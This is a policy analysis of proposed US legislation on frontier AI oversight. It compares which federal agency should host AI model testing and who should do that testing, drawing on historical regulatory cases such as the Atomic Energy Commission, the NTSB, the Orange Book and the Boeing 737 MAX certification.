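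The NSA review is the only one of the three likely to change the model before customers get it. The government would learn of the break-in soonest under the FRONTIER Act.

### If a review misses its deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, the developer may release the model if the government fails to finish its review in time. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and can go ahead if a waiting period, usually 30 days, ends without a request for more information or a lawsuit. A drug company, however, still can't sell a drug if the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for reviewing it.

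Automatic release protects Marlow from an agency that is slow, short of staff or unwilling to make an unpopular decision. It also makes the NSA set priorities. But the most capable models will often take the longest to test, so the agency would be most likely to run out of time on the models that matter most. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly. Congress could prevent that by starting the 30-day period only when the agency has everything it asked for.

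If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, a backlog could pause releases without any official having chosen the pause or having to defend it. A compromise would let the release go ahead unless a named official signed a finding that the model was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work roughly like this, although their standard of imminent catastrophe is too high to cover most doubts a reviewer might have on day 60.

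Officials can also miss earlier deadlines. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. Until the department wrote them, companies would have little detail on what they had to build.

### State laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject. It can set a federal ceiling, which bars states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. The choice between them may decide whether any of the stronger bills passes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

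| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Overrides laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Overrides weaker state laws and keeps more protective ones |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Sets a floor and lets states adopt stronger rules |
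| Anthropic's draft | Overrides certain state laws, such as California's |

Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules for a product that companies sell in every state. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say the bill would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill unusually promising and stresses that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

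The June draft's wording could override many more state laws than the three on frontier models, because it covers training, fine-tuning and the tests a company runs before release. Bullock compares it with a Supreme Court case on pig slaughter. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. By the same logic, a state law on children's use of chatbots might be struck down if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

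Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He worried mainly that it would block laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grow. The July bill is narrower, but its preemption has no end date, and states would not automatically regain their powers if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties.

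Trahan switched to supporting a federal floor, which states could exceed, in November, after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, so a floor takes away much of what he gained from the compromise. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling.

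### What lapses in January

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law lapses with it. That includes the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the American AI Security Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Sanders-Casar ban and Obernolte's CAISI bill, even though a committee has approved it. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a month before the end of this Congress. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but committees have to start over.

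The Great American AI Act, the SAFE AI Act outline, Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's principles can't lapse, because nobody has introduced them as bills.

Lieu wants his bill passed before the deadline. He will have more influence afterwards because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, in November. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

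Lawmakers also have to decide which committee writes the law. Lieu's bill went to Homeland Security, Gottheimer's to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence, and Obernolte's CAISI bill to Science. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

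## Which department should house it, or should it stand alone?

The sponsors of these bills disagree about which department should do the work, a disagreement that predates the bills. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of extreme AI risks but did not choose who should run it. Their options were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency and a coordinating body drawn from several departments.

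Suppose government testers suspect that Marlow 5, the invented model, can help someone make a nerve agent. They need colleagues who know enough chemistry and machine learning to judge whether it can, and a secure room to test it in. Marlow has to trust them with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Their boss should have nothing to lose if the tests show the model is dangerous. If Marlow ignores the result, somebody nearby in government needs the legal power to act, and if the danger is urgent, somebody has to reach the president that day.

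The table rates the candidates on those six needs.

| Host | Technical staff | Classified facilities | Industry's trust | Conflict with main mission | Legal powers already held | Access to the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Small, highly regarded team | Mostly borrowed | High | Mild: also promotes the use of AI | None over developers | Weak |
| Commerce outside NIST | CAISI's team, if it moved | Mostly borrowed | Mixed | Strong: growth and exports | Export controls, industry surveys | Through the secretary |
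| Energy | Over 40,000 at the laboratories, few of them testers of frontier models | Extensive | Fairly good | Strong: develops and promotes AI for science | Control of nuclear secrets | Good: secretary sits on the National Security Council |
| NSA | Strong in cyber, weaker in biology | Extensive | Divided | Strong: uses models and software flaws for spying | Decides which models the June order covers | Good |
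| Homeland Security | Cyber specialists, after heavy losses | Some | Little tested | Mild: other priorities | Orders to civilian agencies about their computers | Through the secretary |
| New agency | None at first | None at first | Unknown | None, if Congress keeps its mission narrow | None until Congress grants them | Depends on the law |

### NIST

The argument for NIST is that the job is mostly measurement and developers already give its staff access. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, published at the start of Trump's second term, calls on the administration and Congress to continue the institute's technical work. Its staff would evaluate the newest models and judge how well developers had reduced specific, realistic risks.

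Developers worry about their secrets as well as their release dates. In March 2026 the centre joined OpenMined, a non-profit, in developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

A civilian laboratory can also share its findings with the public and other researchers. According to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, analysts thought this sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. But officials stopped most of CAISI's publications while it was still at NIST, so a civilian host doesn't guarantee openness.

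NIST is weaker on facilities. FAS cites reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling", and CAISI relies on other agencies for much of its classified work. NIST also promotes the technology it tests. In August 2026 it joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up research with AI (NIST, 2026). It will carry out two efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.

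Its distance from the president is easier to fix, and fixing it would not require moving the centre. FAS proposes a law making the director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put threat assessments into the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of senior officials.

### Commerce outside NIST

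Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would make this move. Under the draft, CAISI would license auditors, a job that fits awkwardly within NIST, a laboratory that avoids regulating anyone.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government under a long contract. Such centres can usually hire faster and pay more than a government office. The paper argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work needs.

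Commerce already has the most useful legal powers of any candidate, including the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. It also considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using their software without a licence, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Those powers may make companies less willing to cooperate. After what happened to Mythos, a developer might treat every test as the first step towards an export order and show the testers less, especially if the testers moved closer to the officials who issue such orders.

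Transformer reports that some lawmakers think the department's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. The proposed laboratory would have the same conflict, because its tasks include both finding AI security risks and promoting the adoption of American AI products abroad.

### The Energy Department

Energy can offer the most scientists. It has more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at 17 national laboratories, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill from Joe Manchin, then a senator. The bill also cites the classified computers the department uses to maintain the nuclear stockpile. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy for their compulsory programme, which would combine secure testing with safety criteria that a model must meet before sale, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going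 to market* (2025). The Energy Secretary, unlike the Commerce Secretary, has a seat on the National Security Council by law.

The staff figure overstates the department's capacity for this work, because most of those people work on other things. Its enormous computers also matter less than they seem to. FAS cites an estimate that a cluster for evaluating frontier models needs only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Testers need Energy for a building that foreign intelligence services can't get into and for people cleared to discuss weapons design.

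The centre can get much of that without moving. FAS suggests that it use the laboratories' classified computers at first, then build a small high-security facility of its own and send less sensitive work to Energy.

Energy also has a conflict of interest at least as serious as Commerce's. It runs the Genesis Mission and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its own partners' products. Except where nuclear secrets are involved, it has little legal power over a commercial developer.

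### The NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so its specialists can judge whether a simulated attack is realistic. It has also evaluated commercial computers, starting in the 1980s. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that the administration's plans appeared to favour having the intelligence agencies lead model testing, while those agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should do it. The June order then made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models count as covered. By August the agency's deputy director was saying that it wanted access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

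Companies have less reason to trust a process they can't see. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA labels a model through a "classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't opt out of the label. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised both the order's classified process and the halt to CAISI's publications in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

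The NSA's history with NIST adds to the problem. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. The NSA also uses software flaws to spy, which gives it a reason to keep some of them secret.

The NSA's parent department, the Defense Department, is also a customer of the AI companies the NSA would evaluate. In February 2026 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos anyway by April. If the NSA judged Anthropic's next model too dangerous to release, the company could reasonably suspect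 that the contract dispute had influenced the decision. A favourable result would also be suspect, because the agency wanted the model for its own use.

### Homeland Security

Homeland Security makes the most sense as the host if the main danger is an AI system attacking power stations, hospitals or banks. Its cyber agency, CISA, already works with the companies that run them. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring many of them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department also responds to emergencies, which suits the shutdown power that Lieu and Moran want to give it.

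CISA can issue binding directives too, but these tell civilian federal agencies how to protect their own computers and don't bind AI developers.

CISA has also been slow to get access to the strongest models. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview but CISA couldn't, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Its parent department doesn't promote the AI industry, but immigration and disasters take up much of the secretary's time, and an AI testing office would have to compete with them for attention.

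### A new agency

A new agency could have safety as its only mission, and Congress could give it the powers it needs from the start. The most ambitious version is the October 2026 framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. The framework, which is not yet a bill, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, as a national bank does, and would create a National AI Charter Authority to oversee these companies.

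Jayapal argues that AI harms spread too fast for enforcement after the event and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter the next offence. She also thinks that when Congress treats privacy, child safety, workers' rights and monopoly as separate problems, lobbyists can stall one narrow bill at a time (Swenson, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System* (2026)). A single charter would cover them all, and a company that broke its terms could lose the right to operate.

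The authority described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) would require high-risk systems to be proven safe in isolated government facilities before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown directly, and executives would certify their company's compliance quarterly under penalty of perjury. Charter fees would fund the authority, so it wouldn't have to wait for an appropriation.

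But the authority could grant charters only to companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger ones would need approval from Congress, renewed every ten years. The leading frontier developers are all worth far more than that, so their right to operate would depend on a vote that their lobbyists could try to influence. The framework also doesn't define an "AI company", so it's unclear whether a bank or hospital that trains its own model would count.

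Following the bank model would not require a separate agency either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury and is funded by fees from the banks it supervises.

Independence from the president is harder to secure than it used to be. In 2025, Trump dismissed officials including Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Alvin Brown of the National Transportation Safety Board. A new agency might also have fewer allies in the cabinet when it needed the president's attention.

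### Should promotion and safety share a roof?

According to Transformer, some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, Defense or State Department because Commerce's mission is to promote growth. Their concern reflects a common rule of government design that whoever promotes an industry shouldn't also judge its safety.

Four American cases support the narrower rule that the people who judge safety shouldn't answer to a manager who stands to lose if they find problems. Moving them to another agency can help, but in these cases it wasn't enough on its own, and it wasn't always necessary.

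### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to license the reactors and regulate their safety. By the early 1970s the two jobs were in open conflict. Small-scale tests in Idaho had cast doubt on the emergency systems meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe broke. At long public hearings, engineers from the commission's laboratories said they doubted its assurances, and some complained that managers had discouraged them from speaking up. The official who controlled much of the safety research was also responsible for developing a new type of reactor.

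Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Weapons work and reactor development went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited staff and many habits from its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced regulation. Later critics argued instead that an agency that gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity will be too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

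Commerce promotes American AI and employs the people who test it, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. But the commission's officials could approve a reactor they had helped to develop, and CAISI has no such power over AI models. The parallel would be much closer if Congress required CAISI's consent before a model could be released. The comparison is already uncomfortable for Energy, which inherited the commission's promotional role and now wants AI to succeed for the sake of its own research.

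### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department. Its members made their own findings but depended on the department for money and administrative support. Investigators often had to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also belonged to the Transportation Department, so in effect they were criticising the department that funded them.

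The board could do little when the regulator didn't act. For example, in June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew out over Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The board recommended that the FAA require changes to the door. Instead, the FAA reached an informal agreement with the manufacturer, which asked airlines to make the changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew out near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

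Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in April 1975, reasoning that no body can properly investigate the work of other agencies while belonging to one of them. The board still can't give orders, but the Transportation Secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any rejection.

This is a good arrangement for investigating AI incidents. If Commerce lifted an export control on an AI model and the model then broke into a hospital's computers, a team that reported to the Commerce Secretary would struggle to say that the secretary had made a mistake. FAS wants the White House to study whether an AI centre needs incident reporting and subpoena powers like the board's.

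The parallel is weaker for routine testing. Crash investigators usually arrive after an accident and can demand the wreckage, while CAISI's testers work before any harm has occurred and need companies to cooperate voluntarily. Independence alone would not have prevented the deaths near Paris, because the board had already made the right recommendation.

### The Minerals Management Service

Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service by order in 1982. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. Strict inspections could slow drilling and so reduce the revenue it collected.

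The inspector general found in 2008 that staff in one of the Minerals Management Service's revenue programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with their employees. A later report found that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and tickets to sporting events. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days.

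A month after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service. One new body took over leasing, another took over safety and a third took over revenue collection. All three remained in his department, and the separation was not complete until October 2011. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the safety bureau investigated incidents and enforced its rules.

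CAISI collects no royalties, so this is the weakest of the four parallels for now. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department arranged for the government to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If the government took a similar stake in a frontier developer, it would profit from releases that its own testers might want to delay. Jayapal's charter fees pose a smaller risk of the same kind. Congress could reduce it by fixing the authority's budget in advance, so that inspectors wouldn't lose their jobs if the authority revoked a charter.

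### The AD-X2 affair

The closest case involves Commerce and NIST. In the early 1950s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, tested AD-X2, a powder that its manufacturer, Jess Ritchie, sold as a way to extend the life of car batteries. The bureau found that it did nothing useful. Ritchie collected testimonials from satisfied customers and complained to Congress.

Sinclair Weeks, Eisenhower's Commerce Secretary, took Ritchie's side. He said the bureau had not been objective enough because it had ignored the market's verdict, and in March 1953 he forced out its director, Allen Astin. Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the bureau's employees were reportedly ready to resign. Weeks let Astin stay temporarily in April and reinstated him permanently in August. That autumn a National Academy of Sciences committee confirmed that the bureau's work had been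 sound. Astin remained director until 1969, and the bureau never left Commerce.

The affair shows that a secretary who wants to help a business can punish a laboratory for an inconvenient result, and that a laboratory can survive this without moving to another department. Astin kept his job because outsiders could check his work. Any competent chemist could buy the powder and a few batteries and repeat the test.

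Few people outside the developer and the government can repeat a test of an unreleased AI model, particularly when the findings are secret. When the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI in April 2026, the dispute was about his former employer, not a test, and he didn't get his job back. Scientists who might have defended the centre's later findings about American models haven't been able to read most of them. Publishing its findings would protect CAISI better than moving to another department would if a politician tried to repeat what Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks did in 1953, when he forced out the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

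### What a move would cost

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to open 100 days after President Ford signed the law that created it because it took over a large, experienced regulatory staff. CAISI has a small team that would be easy to lose, and the loss of a few specialists could stop whole lines of testing. Three people have left its top job in about a year, by Straight Arrow News's count. If CAISI moved to the NSA, its staff would need top-secret clearances and polygraph tests, which could drive away people who joined a civilian laboratory.

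FAS estimates that its plan, which leaves the centre in Commerce, would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months. The set-up alone would cost at least ten times CAISI's 2026 funding. A free-standing agency would also need its own lawyers, recruiters and security office, which NIST and Commerce now provide for CAISI.

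The centre's agreements with developers would probably need renegotiating too. Companies might use the occasion to ask for narrower terms, and several new models could come out before everyone had signed.

Congress adds further delays because each possible host answers to different committees. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would put its programme in the Energy Department, but the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A separate Senate committee oversees Energy and could claim a role. Commerce and Energy are also funded through different annual spending bills, so appropriators would have to fund the centre from a budget that had never included it.

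Creating a new department doesn't settle such disputes either. In 2004, a year after the Department of Homeland Security opened, the 9/11 Commission counted 88 congressional committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to answer to.

Obernolte's CAISI bill would postpone the choice. It calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST for another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some of the bill's supporters wanted to authorise closer to $100 million a year, but a House rule on spending limited them to $20 million.

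## Who should test the models, and can testing keep pace?

Who should test the models is a separate question from which department should house CAISI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department but differ on who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. Developers can also test their own models while someone else checks the work, which is roughly what the White House Accord asks of its signatories.

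| | Government staff test | Licensed private auditors test | Developers test under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer, as the auditor's client | The developer; taxpayers pay the supervisors |
| Who sees the weights | Testers, if the government has a secure enough computer; otherwise they work on the developer's machines | Auditors, usually on the developer's premises | The developer's own staff |
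| Who may handle classified data | Testers with security clearances | Only auditors whom the government has cleared | Only cleared employees, so supervisors can share little |
| Incentive to go easy | Political pressure, a long queue, hopes of a job at a developer | Fear of losing the client | The launch date, bonuses and loyalty to colleagues |

Testers can do a lot without a model's weights by sending it questions and reading its replies. But FAS points out that certain evaluations need full access to the weights, and some of those also use secret data. Suppose testers want to know whether Marlow 5, the invented model, can help someone design a nuclear weapon. Marlow doesn't want the weights to leave its building, because anyone who copies them has the model. The Energy Department doesn't want its questions to enter Marlow's building, because good questions about weapons design reveal something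 about the answers. Cleared government testers can run the model and the questions together on their own secure computer. A private auditor would need the same clearances and a similarly secure room.

### Government staff

The small number of frontier developers also favours government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and questions why Congress would build a new industry of private assessors for so few. It compares the idea with FedRAMP, which uses private assessors to check cloud services before federal agencies buy them. FedRAMP needs private firms because government staff couldn't handle the volume. With so few developers, government testers could start sooner, and developers wouldn't pay their own examiners.

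The US government has tested the security of commercial computer systems before. In 1983 the NSA's computer security centre, later called the National Computer Security Center, published criteria that soon became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of their cover. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for designs that the maker had checked with formal mathematical methods. Vendors paid no fee for an evaluation but had to write extensive documentation. Government evaluators and staff from non-profit contractors then studied the design and tested the product.

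Evaluations commonly took one to three years. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994. In July 1995 it received a C2 rating, a middling grade that many federal buyers wanted, but Microsoft had already released NT 3.51. The rating also applied only to computers with no network connection, and most offices didn't use Windows that way.

People complained much more about the centre's slowness than about its leniency. Its evaluators couldn't keep up with updates to products that already had a rating. As a partial remedy, from 1989 the centre trained vendors' employees to do much of the work of assessing those updates, and its own staff checked the results.

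If evaluating a frontier model took a year, the developer would almost always have replaced the model by the end. AI testers can finish in weeks because they mostly examine what a model does and don't try to verify its whole design. This gives weaker assurance, since a model may do something in use that it never did in a test.

### How licensed auditors would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a detailed plan for licensing private auditors. Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November but had not released the full text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

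Under the July text, an under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The process would then go like this:

1. A would-be auditor submits a plan. It describes the tests the auditor will use, how it will prescribe fixes and check them, how it will keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff.
2. The under secretary grants a licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
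3. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed auditor and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. This duty covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.
4. At least every six months, the auditor sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a softer version.
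5. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about any recommended fixes. The auditor has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
6. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the under secretary its response and the auditor's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to repeat a surprising result or to reassess a model after an incident. An auditor must lose its licence if it is no longer independent, if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection. In that last case, it can keep the licence by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

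Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation prefer this approach over technical standards fixed in law, and the Orange Book's history gives them some support. It was designed mainly for stand-alone computers, and by 1987 the NSA had to publish a separate volume on how to apply it to networks.

The July text sets a strange standard for a private company to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An auditor can measure whether Marlow 5 helps with a nerve agent, but no test will show how large a speedup in medical research would justify that help. An optimistic enough estimate of the benefits could justify nearly any risk.

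How auditors are paid is a more familiar problem. The bill requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and it forbids the developer to tie that auditor's pay to the result. The section on IVOs has no such clause and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's rules. Even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer, because it wants the contract again next year. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions the usual remedies, which are rotating auditors and having someone independent select them. For example, the under secretary could collect a fee from Marlow and choose the auditor.

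The plan also depends on an industry that barely exists. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the under secretary first licenses one that has room for a client, so it never begins if no firm qualifies. If only two firms qualify, officials might hesitate to revoke one's licence, because that could leave half the leading developers without an auditor. Financial regulators had the same worry after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms to audit most big American companies.

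The threat of a lawsuit won't do much to keep auditors honest either. The bill would protect licensed IVOs from claims over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps few firms would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main sanction. The July text also keeps a weakness of the June draft by letting a developer respond to an auditor's report and fix nothing, without penalty.

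### What happened when private laboratories took over

In the late 1990s the United States moved from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria, a security standard it developed with Canada and several European countries. NIST accredited private laboratories, vendors paid them to do the testing, and a small government team reviewed the results.

This relieved the shortage of government evaluators, but certification was still slow. Windows 2000 went on sale in February 2000 and received its certificate in October 2002, a year after Microsoft launched Windows XP. Microsoft probably accounted for part of the delay, since it had to prepare the product and its documents. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, also criticized the incentives, because vendors could look for the laboratory most likely to go easy on them.

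Officials later sped up testing by writing a fixed list of requirements for each type of product and giving laboratories about six months to finish. Short, repeatable tests are a sensible way to check whether a model's cyber skills have grown since the last version, but they are likely to miss dangers that nobody thought to list.

NIST's programme for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, shows that a queue can form at government review even when there are plenty of private testers. NIST and its Canadian partner set it up in 1995. Accredited laboratories test a module at the vendor's expense, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies generally need that certificate before relying on a module to protect sensitive data.

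By the early 2020s, a laboratory's finished report often waited more than a year for a government reviewer. In 2024 NIST began giving some modules interim certificates after a lighter review, valid for two years instead of the usual five. The queue could also make agencies less safe, because when a vendor repaired a flaw, the new version often needed its own approval. An agency might then have to choose between certified software with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

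The FRONTIER Act could create a similar queue at the under secretary's office. If ten companies met the bill's lower threshold for large developers ($50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending over three years), they would normally send 40 quarterly summaries a year on the risks of models in internal use, plus ten audit reports. If five of them were also large enough to need an IVO, the IVOs would add at least ten assessments. That makes at least 60 documents a year, not counting incident reports, and the bill gives the office no money. A competent team could manage that many documents, but two generalists would soon fall behind.

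### Developers under supervision

Marlow's engineers know Marlow 5 better than any outsider. They can test it every day during training without waiting for access, and the weights never leave the company. Supervisors then have to make sure that the engineers run the right tests and report bad results.

For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised some employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Their employer pays them, but they are supposed to act for the regulator. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in the authorisation programme.

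The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials didn't understand how much had changed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

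Investigators for the House transportation committee later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure. An engineer who delays a certificate can annoy the manager who decides on promotions, even though the engineer has a formal duty to the FAA. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who holds these jobs and set penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

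Congress did not abolish the system, partly because of the expense. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Most aircraft that passed through delegated certification have flown safely, so the crashes don't prove that developers can never test their own products. An AI regulator should worry about the supervisors' ignorance of a late change, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. If Marlow gives its supervisors test results from January and ships a stronger version in March, the supervisors will have approved a different model from the one customers use.

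Supervisors need to be able to rerun some tests on the final version without much warning. This takes their own skilled staff, so self-testing lets the government employ fewer testers, but it still needs some.

### The price of a government team

Frontier AI has far fewer products than the thousands that aviation regulators oversee, and testing them costs much less. FAS proposes an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

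Between 40% and 60% of the staff would work on evaluations and other technical research. Another 25% to 35% would work on security, including red-teaming and assessing how people could misuse or weaponise a model. Most of the rest would be managers, lawyers, procurement staff and people who run the computers.

FAS wants the secure site to meet "Security Level 5", the top level in a guide that the research organisation RAND wrote on protecting model weights. A site at that level could withstand an attack by a hostile state. The core computers would have no connection to outside networks. FAS warns that such a site takes a long time to build, and that if the centre held weights without one, the risk of theft would be unacceptable.

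Although these sums are large compared with CAISI's current budget, they are a tiny fraction of what the industry spends on AI development. By the FRONTIER Act's definition, five of the largest developers must together have spent at least $50 billion on AI development in three years, or nearly $17 billion a year. Even the highest running cost in the FAS plan is less than 1% of that yearly amount. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the June draft would let CAISI charge fees to large developers and IVOs, which could cover at least part of the cost.

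### An illustration: two dozen models a year

There is no official count of frontier releases in 2026 because each bill defines frontier models differently. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements by May 2026, 21 months after it signed the first two. That is about 23 a year, though some of the models were never released publicly. The calculation below assumes 24 releases in 2026 and uses invented staffing figures.

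Each review lasts 30 days and needs 12 testers, three for each of four areas: cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, the model's ability to act alone, and safeguards. At 24 reviews a year, an average of about two are under way at once (24 × 30 ÷ 365), which takes 24 testers. Testers also need time to write new tests, finish reports and take holidays. If they spend half their time on live reviews, the centre needs about 48 of them.

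| Workload | Reviews at once | Testers at work | Testers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 new models | 2 | 24 | 48 |
| The same, in a busy month | 4 | 48 | 96 |
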